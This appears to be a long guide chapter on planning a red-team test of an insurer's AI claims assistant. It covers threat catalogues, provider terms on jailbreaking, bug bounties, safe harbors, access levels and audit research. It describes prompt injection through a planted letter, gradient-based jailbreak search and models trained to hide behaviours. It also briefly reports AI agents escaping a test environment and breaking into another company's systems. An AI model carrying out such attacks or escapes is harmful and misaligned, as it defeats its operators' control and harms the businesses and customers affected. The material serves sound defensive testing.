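After writing its objectives, the insurer can compare them with published lists of risks. Version 1 of the *OWASP AI Testing Guide* (OWASP, 2025), released in November 2025, divides tests into four layers. OWASP's files for the guide contain 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data.

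Several of the tests match the insurer's objectives, including those for indirect prompt injection (through a document, for example), sensitive data leaks and hallucinations, which are answers that the model makes up. Others cover risks that the objectives miss. One is resource exhaustion, since someone could flood the assistant with requests until it stops working or runs up a huge bill. Another is over-reliance on AI, since handlers might not check the summaries at all. The insurer should either add an objective for each gap or write down why it doesn't need one.

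The guide also has a test for disclosure of the system prompt. A leak may not matter if the insurer's prompt contains only instructions about tone and sources, but it would be serious if the prompt gives the claim value below which nobody checks for fraud. The test is the same in both cases, and only someone who knows the insurer's business can judge whether the result is important.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This catalogue is organised by tactics instead, which are aims that an attacker may pursue during an attack. The July 2026 release contains 16 tactics, such as reconnaissance, privilege escalation and exfiltration (stealing data). Each tactic has specific techniques under it, with maturity labels such as "feasible", "demonstrated" and "realized".

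The insurer can use the tactics to work backwards from a failure. To cause a false claim, a garage must first learn that the assistant reads scanned letters (reconnaissance) and then get a letter into the store (initial access). The insurer should check any assumption it has made that nobody outside knows how the store works.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the catalogue has moved to monthly releases and that the collaboration contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. The insurer should therefore record which release it used. It should also list any relevant categories it didn't test, since OWASP counts gaps in coverage as findings.

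Neither MITRE's list nor OWASP's can supply the test objectives. MITRE describes "impact" as an attempt to manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in or destroy AI systems and data. That description fits an insurer and a hospital equally well, so it doesn't help an insurer's head of claims decide whether ten false claims a month would be a nuisance or a reason to postpone. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also note that these catalogues identify techniques but don't fully specify when the resulting behaviour counts as a successful penetration. When OWASP (2025) announced a separate guide to red teaming generative AI, it told readers to identify the threats most relevant to their own use first, and then turn to the recommended test categories.

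The same caution applies to testing software. CSET argues that every tool has a threat model built into it, citing Garak, which concentrates on prompt injection. A tool that tries to trick an email assistant into leaking secrets won't fully cover the risk that the assistant destroys something on its own. If the insurer picks a tool first, it may end up testing the risks the tool's developers had in mind.

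### Where the definition falls short

Some ordinary break-ins fit the definition awkwardly. Suppose a customer changes a number in a web address and sees another customer's file, without the model playing any part. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say their definition still covers conventional attacks, but its formal wording requires AI-governed behaviour. The insurer should treat the objective as failed regardless, and the testers should report it, because one customer has seen another's file.

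A harder problem is who sets the objectives, which Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge are partly normative. The insurer's table includes an objective against promising cover that the policy excludes, which could cost the insurer money, but none against telling a customer that she isn't covered when she is, which could lead her to lose the claim. The people who wrote the table thought first of their own losses and need not have intended the omission.

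NIST's AI Risk Management Framework says that a broad set of interested parties should inform the decision to deploy an AI system. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, many professionals in AI ethics and safety want developers to include the public and third parties in their evaluations, but few people have tried this on a large scale. The insurer could at least ask its complaints staff and a consumer group to propose objectives, and record any it rejects. The head of claims would still decide, but others could see which proposals she had rejected.

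Even a broad group will miss some harms. Suppose a separated couple still share a home insurance policy. One of them has moved away for her own safety and given the insurer a new postal address, and the other coaxes the assistant into revealing it. He is a customer asking about his own policy, so the assistant hasn't shown one customer's file to another. If no other objective covers the address, this is only a "behavioural susceptibility" under the definition, although it may be the most dangerous thing the testers find. Testers need permission to report serious harms outside the listed objectives, and the head of claims needs a quick way to add new ones.

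The definition also excludes failures without an attacker. If the assistant tells an honest customer that her policy covers flood damage when it doesn't, that is a non-security failure, however much it harms her. This boundary is reasonable for a security test, because occasional wrong answers need different remedies from wrong answers that an attacker can produce at will. But the head of claims has to decide about the launch as a whole. CSET takes a wider view of threat models and includes one without an attacker, in which ordinary users act on a chatbot's false legal advice and may face fines or court sanctions. OWASP also covers problems other than attacks, including bias, hallucination and the gradual decline of a model's performance. The insurer can keep its penetration test narrow if someone else tests for ordinary errors and reports to the head of claims before the launch.

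### Do fixed objectives stifle exploration?

A list of objectives can keep testers from making unexpected discoveries, which may be the most valuable, if the plan also dictates every prompt. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends fixing matters such as the decision, the target, the limits of the testers' authority and the standard of evidence, then leaving testers free to explore within those rules. Sinha and colleagues also accept speculative threat models as a way to discover new attacks, especially for researchers.

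Testers who have to work through every objective may have no time left to explore. The insurer could set aside two of the testers' ten days for attacks that nobody listed. If the testers found anything serious, they could write a failure criterion for it and test it in the same way as the listed objectives.

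## Who has to permit the test?

The insurer's senior management can sign the rules of engagement, but they can only permit testing of what the insurer controls. If the assistant runs on a hosted model, another company owns the model, and the insurer accepted that company's terms when it opened its account. The testers could still break those terms even with the insurer's signature. With a self-hosted model, there is no provider to ask, but the model's licence, the owner of the machines and the law still limit what the testers may do.

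If the hosted model is Claude, the test falls under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's products. That includes businesses that use the API, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and end users of products built on Claude, so the policy covers a tester who only types into the insurer's website. It forbids intentionally bypassing the products' guardrails without Anthropic's prior authorisation, for example through prompt injection or jailbreaking (prompting a model in a way that gets round its safeguards).

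The same policy allows security research on systems that the researcher owns, or whose owner has agreed to it. But that exemption is in the section on breaking into computers and networks, while the ban on jailbreaking is in a section on abuse of Anthropic's own platform. The insurer can rely on the exemption if its testers use Claude to look for security flaws in the insurer's login page, but it may not cover attacks on Claude itself.

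It is unclear whether the ban covers the insurer's most important test, in which a planted letter makes the assistant open a false claim. The letter gets round the insurer's instructions, but the test may not involve any of Anthropic's guardrails or any request that Anthropic would consider harmful, so the clause arguably doesn't apply. However, the clause mentions prompt injection, and Anthropic decides whether to limit, suspend or close an account, so the insurer would do better to ask Anthropic before the test.

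If the testers use the same account as the live assistant, a suspension could also cut off customers, which could do more damage than the test was meant to prevent. The policy forbids getting round a ban by switching to another account. The insurer should therefore ask for a separate test account and have it named in the written permission.

### How the rules differ

Other companies set different rules. Microsoft publishes rules of engagement for security testing of all its online services. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to the Google products that refer to it. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many companies' models, has its own page of rules, *Red Teaming*.

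| Company | What it forbids | What it allows | How to get permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaking and prompt injection without prior authorisation | Security testing of other systems with their owner's consent | Ask Anthropic beforehand |
| OpenAI | "Unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards | Model evaluation and benchmarking, with limits on training other models | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners |
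| Google | Circumventing safety filters, for example by manipulating the model to break Google's policies | Nothing specific to testing | Google may make exceptions, including on scientific or educational grounds |
| Microsoft | Extracting model weights or training data, reaching other customers' data, denial-of-service attacks | Trying to get past an AI system's restrictions, including its system prompt, within one's own tenant | The rules themselves encourage this, but the service terms still apply |
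| OpenRouter | Any red teaming without approval | Red teaming with approval | Apply by email; approval generally takes five business days |

Microsoft's rules are the most permissive for testers. They cover each customer with a tenant (its own part of Microsoft's cloud) and any consultants the customer hires. However, testers who find a flaw in Microsoft's services must stop and report it once they have proved that it exists. They can't use it to collect passwords or move on to other systems, as they might in a conventional penetration test.

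If the insurer buys a model through another company, it may have to satisfy two sets of rules. For example, Microsoft sells access to Claude through its Foundry service. Microsoft would encourage the insurer to try to get past the assistant's restrictions, but Anthropic's policy still covers customers who buy through a cloud company, so the insurer would need Anthropic's authorisation as well.

OpenAI's policy doesn't define "unsolicited". The insurer has asked for the test and OpenAI hasn't, so it is safer to assume that OpenAI has to agree. The explicit permission for evaluation and benchmarking probably covers a scored set of ordinary policy questions, but it may not cover a hostile letter. Exceptions apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions, so a testing firm can't reuse one client's approval for another.

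A company that tests both kinds of model also has to be careful how it uses the results. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' outputs, including those from an evaluation, to train a model intended as a substitute for its own. The insurer therefore can't train its local model on the hosted model's best answers from the test. OpenAI's reason is that such training can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards.

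OpenRouter asks applicants to describe their research or use case, the models and providers they want to test, the types of attack and the expected timeline. A request to any provider could sensibly include the same details, and the insurer could add the account names and the snapshot. OpenRouter doesn't guarantee approval, and people who test without approval risk bans from individual providers or the whole platform. The insurer's test runs from 7 to 18 December. If the insurer applied on the first morning, it could expect an answer on about the 14th, after half of the testing days had passed.

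If the provider refuses or doesn't reply, the insurer can still authorize the tests that bypass the model, such as those of the claims software and the document search. These tests show how much damage the model could do when it follows a planted instruction, but not how often it follows one.

### How common are the restrictions?

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. The researchers sorted the rules into 15 categories. Anthropic's terms had rules in all 15, OpenAI's in 13, Google's in 10, DeepSeek's in 8 and xAI's in 7. All five companies prohibited abuse of their platforms, a category that often includes breaching guardrails. The researchers conclude that the terms would prohibit independent research into how easily a model's guardrails fail, whether or not it is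 called red teaming.

The number of categories is a poor measure of how strict the terms are, because one vague clause can forbid more than ten precise ones. Google has only a few specific clauses in each category. Davidson and colleagues also found it hard to tell which of Google's documents applied to which product, since it has separate terms for the Gemini API and for its APIs in general. Disputes would be heard in Texas under xAI's terms and in Hangzhou under DeepSeek's, and an insurer may want its lawyers to review this before it signs up for either.

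Restrictions on benchmarking or competitive use could affect even a tester who attacks nothing. Abraham and Bucknall found such restrictions in the terms of six of the nine providers they studied. Only Cohere explicitly restricts benchmarking. The other five (Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) restrict using their services for competing products, in language that could plausibly cover benchmarking. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

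The "six of nine" count therefore combines one explicit restriction with five possible ones. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. OpenAI's policy now explicitly allows benchmarking, so the count may already be out of date. An insurer that compares two models to choose one isn't building a competitor, so I expect no provider to object under the competing-product clauses alone. Cohere's wording is a clearer obstacle.

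Together AI, which rents out open-weight models, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", so choosing an open-weight model doesn't always avoid such clauses.

### What do bug bounties cover?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. It also gives them some permission to look for them, within the programme's limits.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm but don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It covers third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent (a model that acts on the user's behalf, such as ChatGPT Agent) and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's data. To qualify, the attack must work at least 50% of the time. The programme also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information,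 and ways to evade its account controls, such as suspensions.

OpenAI's 50% rule determines which reports qualify, and the insurer shouldn't use it as a safety standard. In the invented finding about the garage, the planted letter produced an unwanted claim in 12 of 100 trials. That is far below the threshold, but at the same rate the insurer could expect about 120 false claims from 1,000 such letters.

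OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this public programme. For some of the more dangerous subjects, such as biological risks, it runs private bounty campaigns that researchers can apply to join. The public programme also excludes general ways around OpenAI's content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting a model to use rude language or return information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories, case by case, if the flaw gives a direct path to user harm and the company can take discrete steps to fix it.

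Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of prompts, if it extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Participants apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A tester who found a jailbreak through the programme would therefore need that consent before including it in a client's report. A separate Anthropic programme accepts reports of jailbreaks that unlock dangerous hacking abilities in the company's Claude Fable 5 model.

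Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $250 to $30,000, but generally not for prompt injection that affects only the attacker or for leaks of the system prompt. It directs people who find flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI.

These programmes cover the providers' own products, so the insurer can't treat one as permission to attack its assistant. Its testers can use them to report any flaw they find in the model itself. The rules of engagement should state who makes the report, when the insurer hears about it and who keeps any reward.

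### Why providers restrict testing, and why researchers object

A provider can read a tester's prompts but can't see the contract that authorises the test. Anthropic classes penetration testing as "high-risk dual use" because professionals do it every day, yet it deliberately imitates an attack. The company argues that a legitimate test differs from a harmful one in who does the work and who authorised it. The filters on Fable 5 therefore aim to block penetration testing, and they also block some harmless requests as a safety margin. This argument is about people who use a model to attack other systems, but it also applies to jailbreaks, because a technique that gets a dangerous answer for a researcher can get the same answer for a criminal.

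Researchers reply that the rules mostly deter honest people. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that good-faith testers avoid the weaknesses that malicious users exploit. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised. Some of their colleagues chose safer subjects or shared findings only with close contacts. They also report a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) accuse AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

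The evidence doesn't show how often this happens. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, withheld the details of most suspensions to protect anonymity, and acknowledged that their sample was skewed. They also found that OpenAI's usage policy was often laxly enforced.

The providers' argument is weakest for a test like the insurer's, where the provider knows the customer and can ask to see a signed contract with an end date. The researchers' objections matter most for independent work that might embarrass a provider, because the provider decides whether its critics may run the test.

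### Safe harbor

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two commitments to good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would let them appeal if it did. In return, researchers would stay within scope, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

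The proposal would also stop a company from being the only judge of good faith. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could consider appeals after a suspension. OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety, though the researchers thought its scope was still ambiguous.

The conventional safe harbor in Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) does not cover red teaming or adversarial testing of the company's models. Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research into technical flaws, such as a misconfigured server, and reserves the sole right to decide whether someone acted in good faith. It invites people to report jailbreaks by email but does not extend the same protection to those who look for them.

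In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, launched a standard promise called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. According to HackerOne, the organisation shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively.

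The framework binds only the organisations that adopt it, and only for AI systems they own or control. If the insurer adopted it, the insurer's promise would cover its assistant but wouldn't bind the provider of the hosted model. HackerOne's customers choose separately whether to adopt the framework, so Anthropic's bounty there doesn't show that Anthropic has adopted it. Adopting it also doesn't widen a programme's scope. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their security research. OpenAI, for instance, selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides what work to offer them.

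Other proposals would cover providers that don't volunteer. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbor for good-faith benchmarking, and Davidson and colleagues want policymakers and research institutions to press for a standard "Research Use" addendum to providers' terms. Neither would obviously help the insurer, because the first might require non-commercial intent and the second is modelled on academic licences. A company that pays for a test of its own product would still need ordinary written permission.

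### Verified access can change the target

Some providers now check who their security customers are and relax certain safeguards for those they approve. This partly addresses the providers' concern, but a tester can easily misunderstand what the approval covers.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malware, Red Team Access is for authorised penetration testing, and Specialized Access is for high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids. All three are for using Claude to examine other systems. They adjust only the cybersecurity safeguards, and the Usage Policy still applies in full, including its ban on unauthorised jailbreaking. A firm with Red Team Access could use Claude to look for flaws in the insurer's claims software, but it would still need permission to attack the Claude model inside the assistant.

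The firm would need a second approval even to test the claims software, because membership covers only the firm's own systems by default. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access in two weeks, though reviews are currently taking longer. It aims to decide on a service for clients in about another week. A firm that first applied in early December would probably miss the insurer's test.

OpenAI's scheme also changes the model. The company's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes how verified customers get versions of existing models whose safeguards interfere less with security work. In April, customers in the highest tiers could also request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained further to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. Its weights differ from GPT-5.4's, so an attack that succeeds against it may fail against the model the insurer's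 customers use.

Suppose the testers run the insurer's assistant through a verified account and a planted letter gets through. Customers may be exposed to the same weakness, or their version may have a stricter filter that would have stopped the letter. The target record should therefore give the access tier in the filters row and the exact name of any specially trained model in the snapshot row. The testers can use verified access to prepare their tools, but they should run the trials that count toward the results through an account with the same safeguards as the live assistant.

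A provider can permit testing on a target that matches its live system. For example, in its bounty for biological jailbreaks, Anthropic gives participants a free model alias that reflects its most advanced model and the classifiers live on it. A client negotiating permission for a test could ask for a similar arrangement that matches its own deployment.

### Licences, machines and the law

With a self-hosted model, the licence that comes with the weights replaces the provider's terms of service. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 lets people use and alter the software and lists no forbidden purposes. Other licences restrict what people may do with the model or its outputs. Longpre and colleagues point out that the licence for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual-property litigation.

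Meta can't switch off a downloaded copy of a model the way it could close an account, which is one reason researchers favoured Llama models for red teaming. But it can still withdraw the licence or go to court. Licences also change between releases, so the insurer should keep a copy of the licence that came with its weights next to the hash in the target record, and check any policy that the licence refers to.

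The owner of the machines has to agree too. If the machines are in the insurer's own building, the insurer's management can consent. If the insurer rents them, the cloud company's rules apply. Microsoft allows customers to scan their own virtual machines for vulnerabilities and to test how their applications perform under a surge of traffic, but it prohibits denial-of-service testing. The insurer's testers could therefore check whether a rush of long questions slows the assistant down, provided they agree on a maximum load and stop when they reach it.

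Computer-misuse law depends heavily on authorisation. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits over access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. This is a small worry for an insurer that tests its own server, but the provider of a hosted model might argue that a jailbreak exceeded the access it had granted. Longpre and colleagues consider the legal analysis of attacks on AI models complicated, but they treat the risk as real. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

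Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, another American law, restricts ways to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Some violations are crimes when committed wilfully and for financial gain, which could matter to testers who work for a fee. A company's safe harbor can protect testers from a lawsuit by that company, but it can't waive criminal liability.

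Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the wording doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. Trying to make the assistant leak another customer's file looks like security research, but it is less clear that the policy would protect someone who tests whether the assistant gives harmful advice.

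Some content, particularly images and video, is illegal to generate even for a test, including on a locally hosted model. The insurer's assistant produces only text about insurance, so its testers have little reason to generate such material, and the rules of engagement can forbid it.

Privacy law can also apply. HackerOne warns that some privacy laws leave it unclear whether a researcher's access to personal data counts as a breach that the organisation must report. It suggests that a clear statement of authorisation may help. The insurer can avoid most of this problem by keeping real customers' files out of the test.

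## What can a tester see and change on each kind of target, and what does the provider see?

What testers can see and change depends on the target. Suppose a garage's letter makes the insurer's assistant open a false claim. A tester at the customer's screen sees only a new claim number. With the application's logs, she can also see which letter the search retrieved and what requests the model sent to the claims software. With the model's weights, she can examine the numbers the model computed while processing the letter.

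Testers call the levels of access black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send a system inputs and analyse its outputs. White-box access is full access, so the tester can read the weights, the activations (the model's internal numbers as it processes a text) and the gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output), and can train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between.

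Definitions of grey-box access differ. Casper and colleagues give token probabilities and some activations as examples. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes the typical grey-box investigator as a company that has deployed someone else's model and holds the logs, prompts, document store and records of tool calls, but not the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts some further training of the model as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues classify it as requiring more than grey-box access. A test plan should therefore name the access level and list what the testers can read and change.

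| Access | What the tester can read | What the tester can change | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's replies and their timing | The inputs | Can an attacker cause this failure, and how often? |
| Grey-box | Also some of: token probabilities, system prompt, fetched documents, filter decisions, logs, tool calls | Also some of: system prompt, documents, filters, permissions, sampling settings | Which part of the system let the attack through? How close did a failed attack come? |
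| White-box | Also the weights, activations and gradients | Also the weights and activations | What inside the model is linked to the failure? Could someone retrain the model to stop refusing? |

If the insurer uses a hosted model, its testers have roughly black-box access to the model and grey-box access to the assistant as a whole. If the insurer hosts the model itself, they have white-box access to the weights but probably can't see the data Company B used to train the model. Casper and colleagues call access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results "outside-the-box" access, and a download doesn't usually include all of these materials.

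Even a little extra access, such as to token probabilities, can help a tester. If a model has a 95% chance of starting its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it will do so 20 times in a row about 36% of the time, so 20 straight refusals are weak evidence that it will always refuse. A tester who can read the probability of the first token may spot the risk in a single trial, although a reply that opens with a refusal can still become harmful. Charnock and colleagues note that these probabilities can also help outsiders work out details of a model's architecture, which gives providers a reason to withhold them.

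### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to test, so a tester has to guess which ones matter, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input). A black-box tester can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. She also learns little about how to repair a failure. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation may not match how it reached the answer.

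White-box access allows more kinds of test. Gradients let software search efficiently for damaging inputs, including seemingly nonsensical strings that a person would be unlikely to try. Testers can alter the activations directly to look for failures that are hard to trigger through text. They can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide.

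Casper and colleagues also hope that white-box access can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery. If a white-box tester found that the model's activations didn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, she would have better evidence that this kind of flattery won't occur. They acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

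Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works on any kind of model and carries fewer of the risks of deeper access. They also say its results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the tester queries the system people use, since an app and an API can give different answers under the same model name. They don't claim that black-box access is always sufficient, and they leave open which audits need more.

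Later experiments suggest that how much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the size of these networks, how many queries each could make, and how much of the audited model each could see.

In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor helped most, while access to the classifier's internals made little difference. In another, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no output did no better than chance, however many queries it had, but access to the internals helped considerably.

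In the third task, the auditor had to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Its score measured how reliably it ranked lies above honest replies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal states, it scored 0.90 on average. With 100 transcripts and the internal states from near the model's output, it scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and those internal states, it scored 0.98. Looking deeper into the model added very little. But auditors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on, and for some of these kinds, more access made the results worse.

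Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) challenge the case for white-box access more directly in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and to avoid confessing them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With only ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The white-box tools helped with some models but did worse than the best black-box tools, and one white-box tool cut the success rate to 22.3%.

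This result reflects the investigator's ability as much as its access. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes got useful evidence from a tool but failed to draw the right conclusion. A better investigator might learn more from the same internals. Their best "black-box" tool sends the model raw text without the usual chat template, which a tester can do on her own server but a hosted chat service may not permit.

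None of these experiments measured prompt injection. But the rate at which a planted letter produces false claims is a property of the assistant's outputs, like the difference between groups in the first task, so I expect more trials would help the insurer measure it better than access to activations would. The insurer has more reason to want white-box access if it suspects that someone tampered with the weights before it downloaded them.

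A customer of a hosted service can't choose a higher level of access. Access beyond the black box depends on the developer's discretion, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as highly limited. It may stay limited even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

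### What would a real attacker see?

A stranger who attacks a commercial service has only black-box access, so a black-box test imitates that stranger better. A tester who reads the search logs can adjust a planted letter until the search fetches it every time. The garage can't read those logs, and it may have even less than black-box access, because it sends a letter and never sees the assistant's reply. If the report gives only the success rate of the tester's adjusted letter, it will probably overstate what the garage could do.

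But attackers aren't restricted to the target when they prepare. Casper and colleagues point out that people developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 with full access to an open-weight model, then tried them on the commercial one. A dishonest employee of the insurer may also know the system prompt. Testers have limited time, as Scarfone and colleagues noted about conventional tests, while an attacker might spend months. Extra access can partly make up for that difference.

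If the insurer uses an open-weight model, a white-box attack is much more realistic. Sinha and colleagues warn that developers of such models must defend against attackers with full access, and can't fix copies after release. An attacker who learns which model the insurer uses can download the same weights and practise unnoticed. He still won't have the insurer's documents or system prompt, and if the insurer has trained the model further, his copy will differ from the live model.

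The insurer can get both realism and insight by testing in two stages. Testers first use everything they can see to find weaknesses. They then repeat the promising attacks with only the information and access that the stated attacker would have, and report these results separately. If an attack works only with inside knowledge, the testers should report what that knowledge is and who has it.

### What only a hosted test exercises

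A test on the insurer's own machines can't show how a commercial provider would respond. The provider's filters may block a request, or its software may pass the request to another model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, written when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, describes how queries about hacking, biology and chemistry could go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic put this at under 5% of sessions. An insurance question should rarely trigger the switch, but an attack test might, and the tester would then be measuring a different model. If the API indicates which model answered, she should record that for every trial.

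Providers also look for patterns across conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse may involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so checking each conversation separately isn't enough. This makes account enforcement hard to test fairly. If the insurer's testers send the same hostile letter 100 times from one account and the provider suspends the account after the 60th, they learn that the provider notices a crude, repetitive attack, but not whether it would notice one letter from one garage. If the provider has agreed not to suspend the test account, they can't test enforcement.

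Rate limits cause a similar difficulty. Charnock and colleagues want to know what a model could do at its most dangerous, so they regard a deployed service's guardrails and rate limits as obstacles. The guardrails can hide the model's real abilities, and the limits may leave too few trials for a statistically significant result. But the insurer is buying a product that includes both, so its testers should find out what the assistant does when it reaches a limit. Customers could get half an answer, or the application could repeat a request and open the same claim twice.

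If the insurer uses a web search or file store that the provider runs, the hosted test should also include that live integration, because a local imitation may handle permissions and errors differently. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues more generally for testing from outside, because researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests, even though a company's internal team has the deepest technical access.

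### What only a self-hosted test allows

When an attack succeeds, the insurer wants to know why. The most direct method is to change one component, leave everything else as it was and run the same trials again. Here is an example with invented results:

| Configuration | Unwanted claims in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Complete assistant with the planted letter | 12 |
| Same, without the planted letter | 0 |
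| Same as the first row, with the input filter off | 30 |
| Same as the first row, without the system prompt's warning about instructions in documents | 14 |

The letter is clearly the cause. The filter stops more than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The warning may have no effect, since a difference between 12 and 14 could easily be chance.

Changing one component at a time can mislead when two safeguards overlap. Suppose the filter and a confirmation screen would each stop every attack. If the testers switch off only the filter, the screen still stops every attack and the filter looks useless. If they switch off only the screen, the screen looks useless for the same reason. They have to switch off both to find out what the model does without them, and then restore each in turn.

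The insurer can also do much of this with a hosted model, for the parts it controls. If it hosts the model itself, it can apply the method to the model and the software that runs it. Testers can compare the downloaded weights with a version the insurer has trained further, change the numerical precision, or replace the software that runs the model. They can also examine activations, although the lie-detection results are a reason for caution about a detector trained on one kind of failure.

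They can also keep much fuller logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that some of the best evidence, including the activations and the full text the model received, exists only briefly and is rarely saved. The insurer must therefore decide what to record before the trials begin. In their hypothetical case, a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs and replay the parts it controls. Only the model's provider can check for poisoned training data, and a regulator with only the outputs must infer the cause with much less confidence. An insurer that hosts its own model has the same kinds of evidence as the firm, plus the weights, but would still need Company B's help to investigate the original training.

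### Is the model server exposed?

Self-hosting also gives the insurer a server to protect. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. *Silent Brothers*, published by the security company SentinelLABS in January 2026, describes how the company and Censys, which scans the internet, searched for Ollama servers left open. They found 175,108 in 130 countries over 293 days.

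Fewer hosts than that were open at any one time, since the scans picked up 36% of them only once. A core of about 23,000 generated most of the activity. Many of the hosts were on home or telecom networks, so the count is weak evidence of how often insurers make this mistake, though it does show that the mistake is common in general.

More than 48% of the hosts advertised support for tool calling, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk when a server also lacks proper access controls. A host that advertises this support may not be connected to a valuable database. At least 201 hosts ran standard instructions that explicitly removed the model's safety guardrails.

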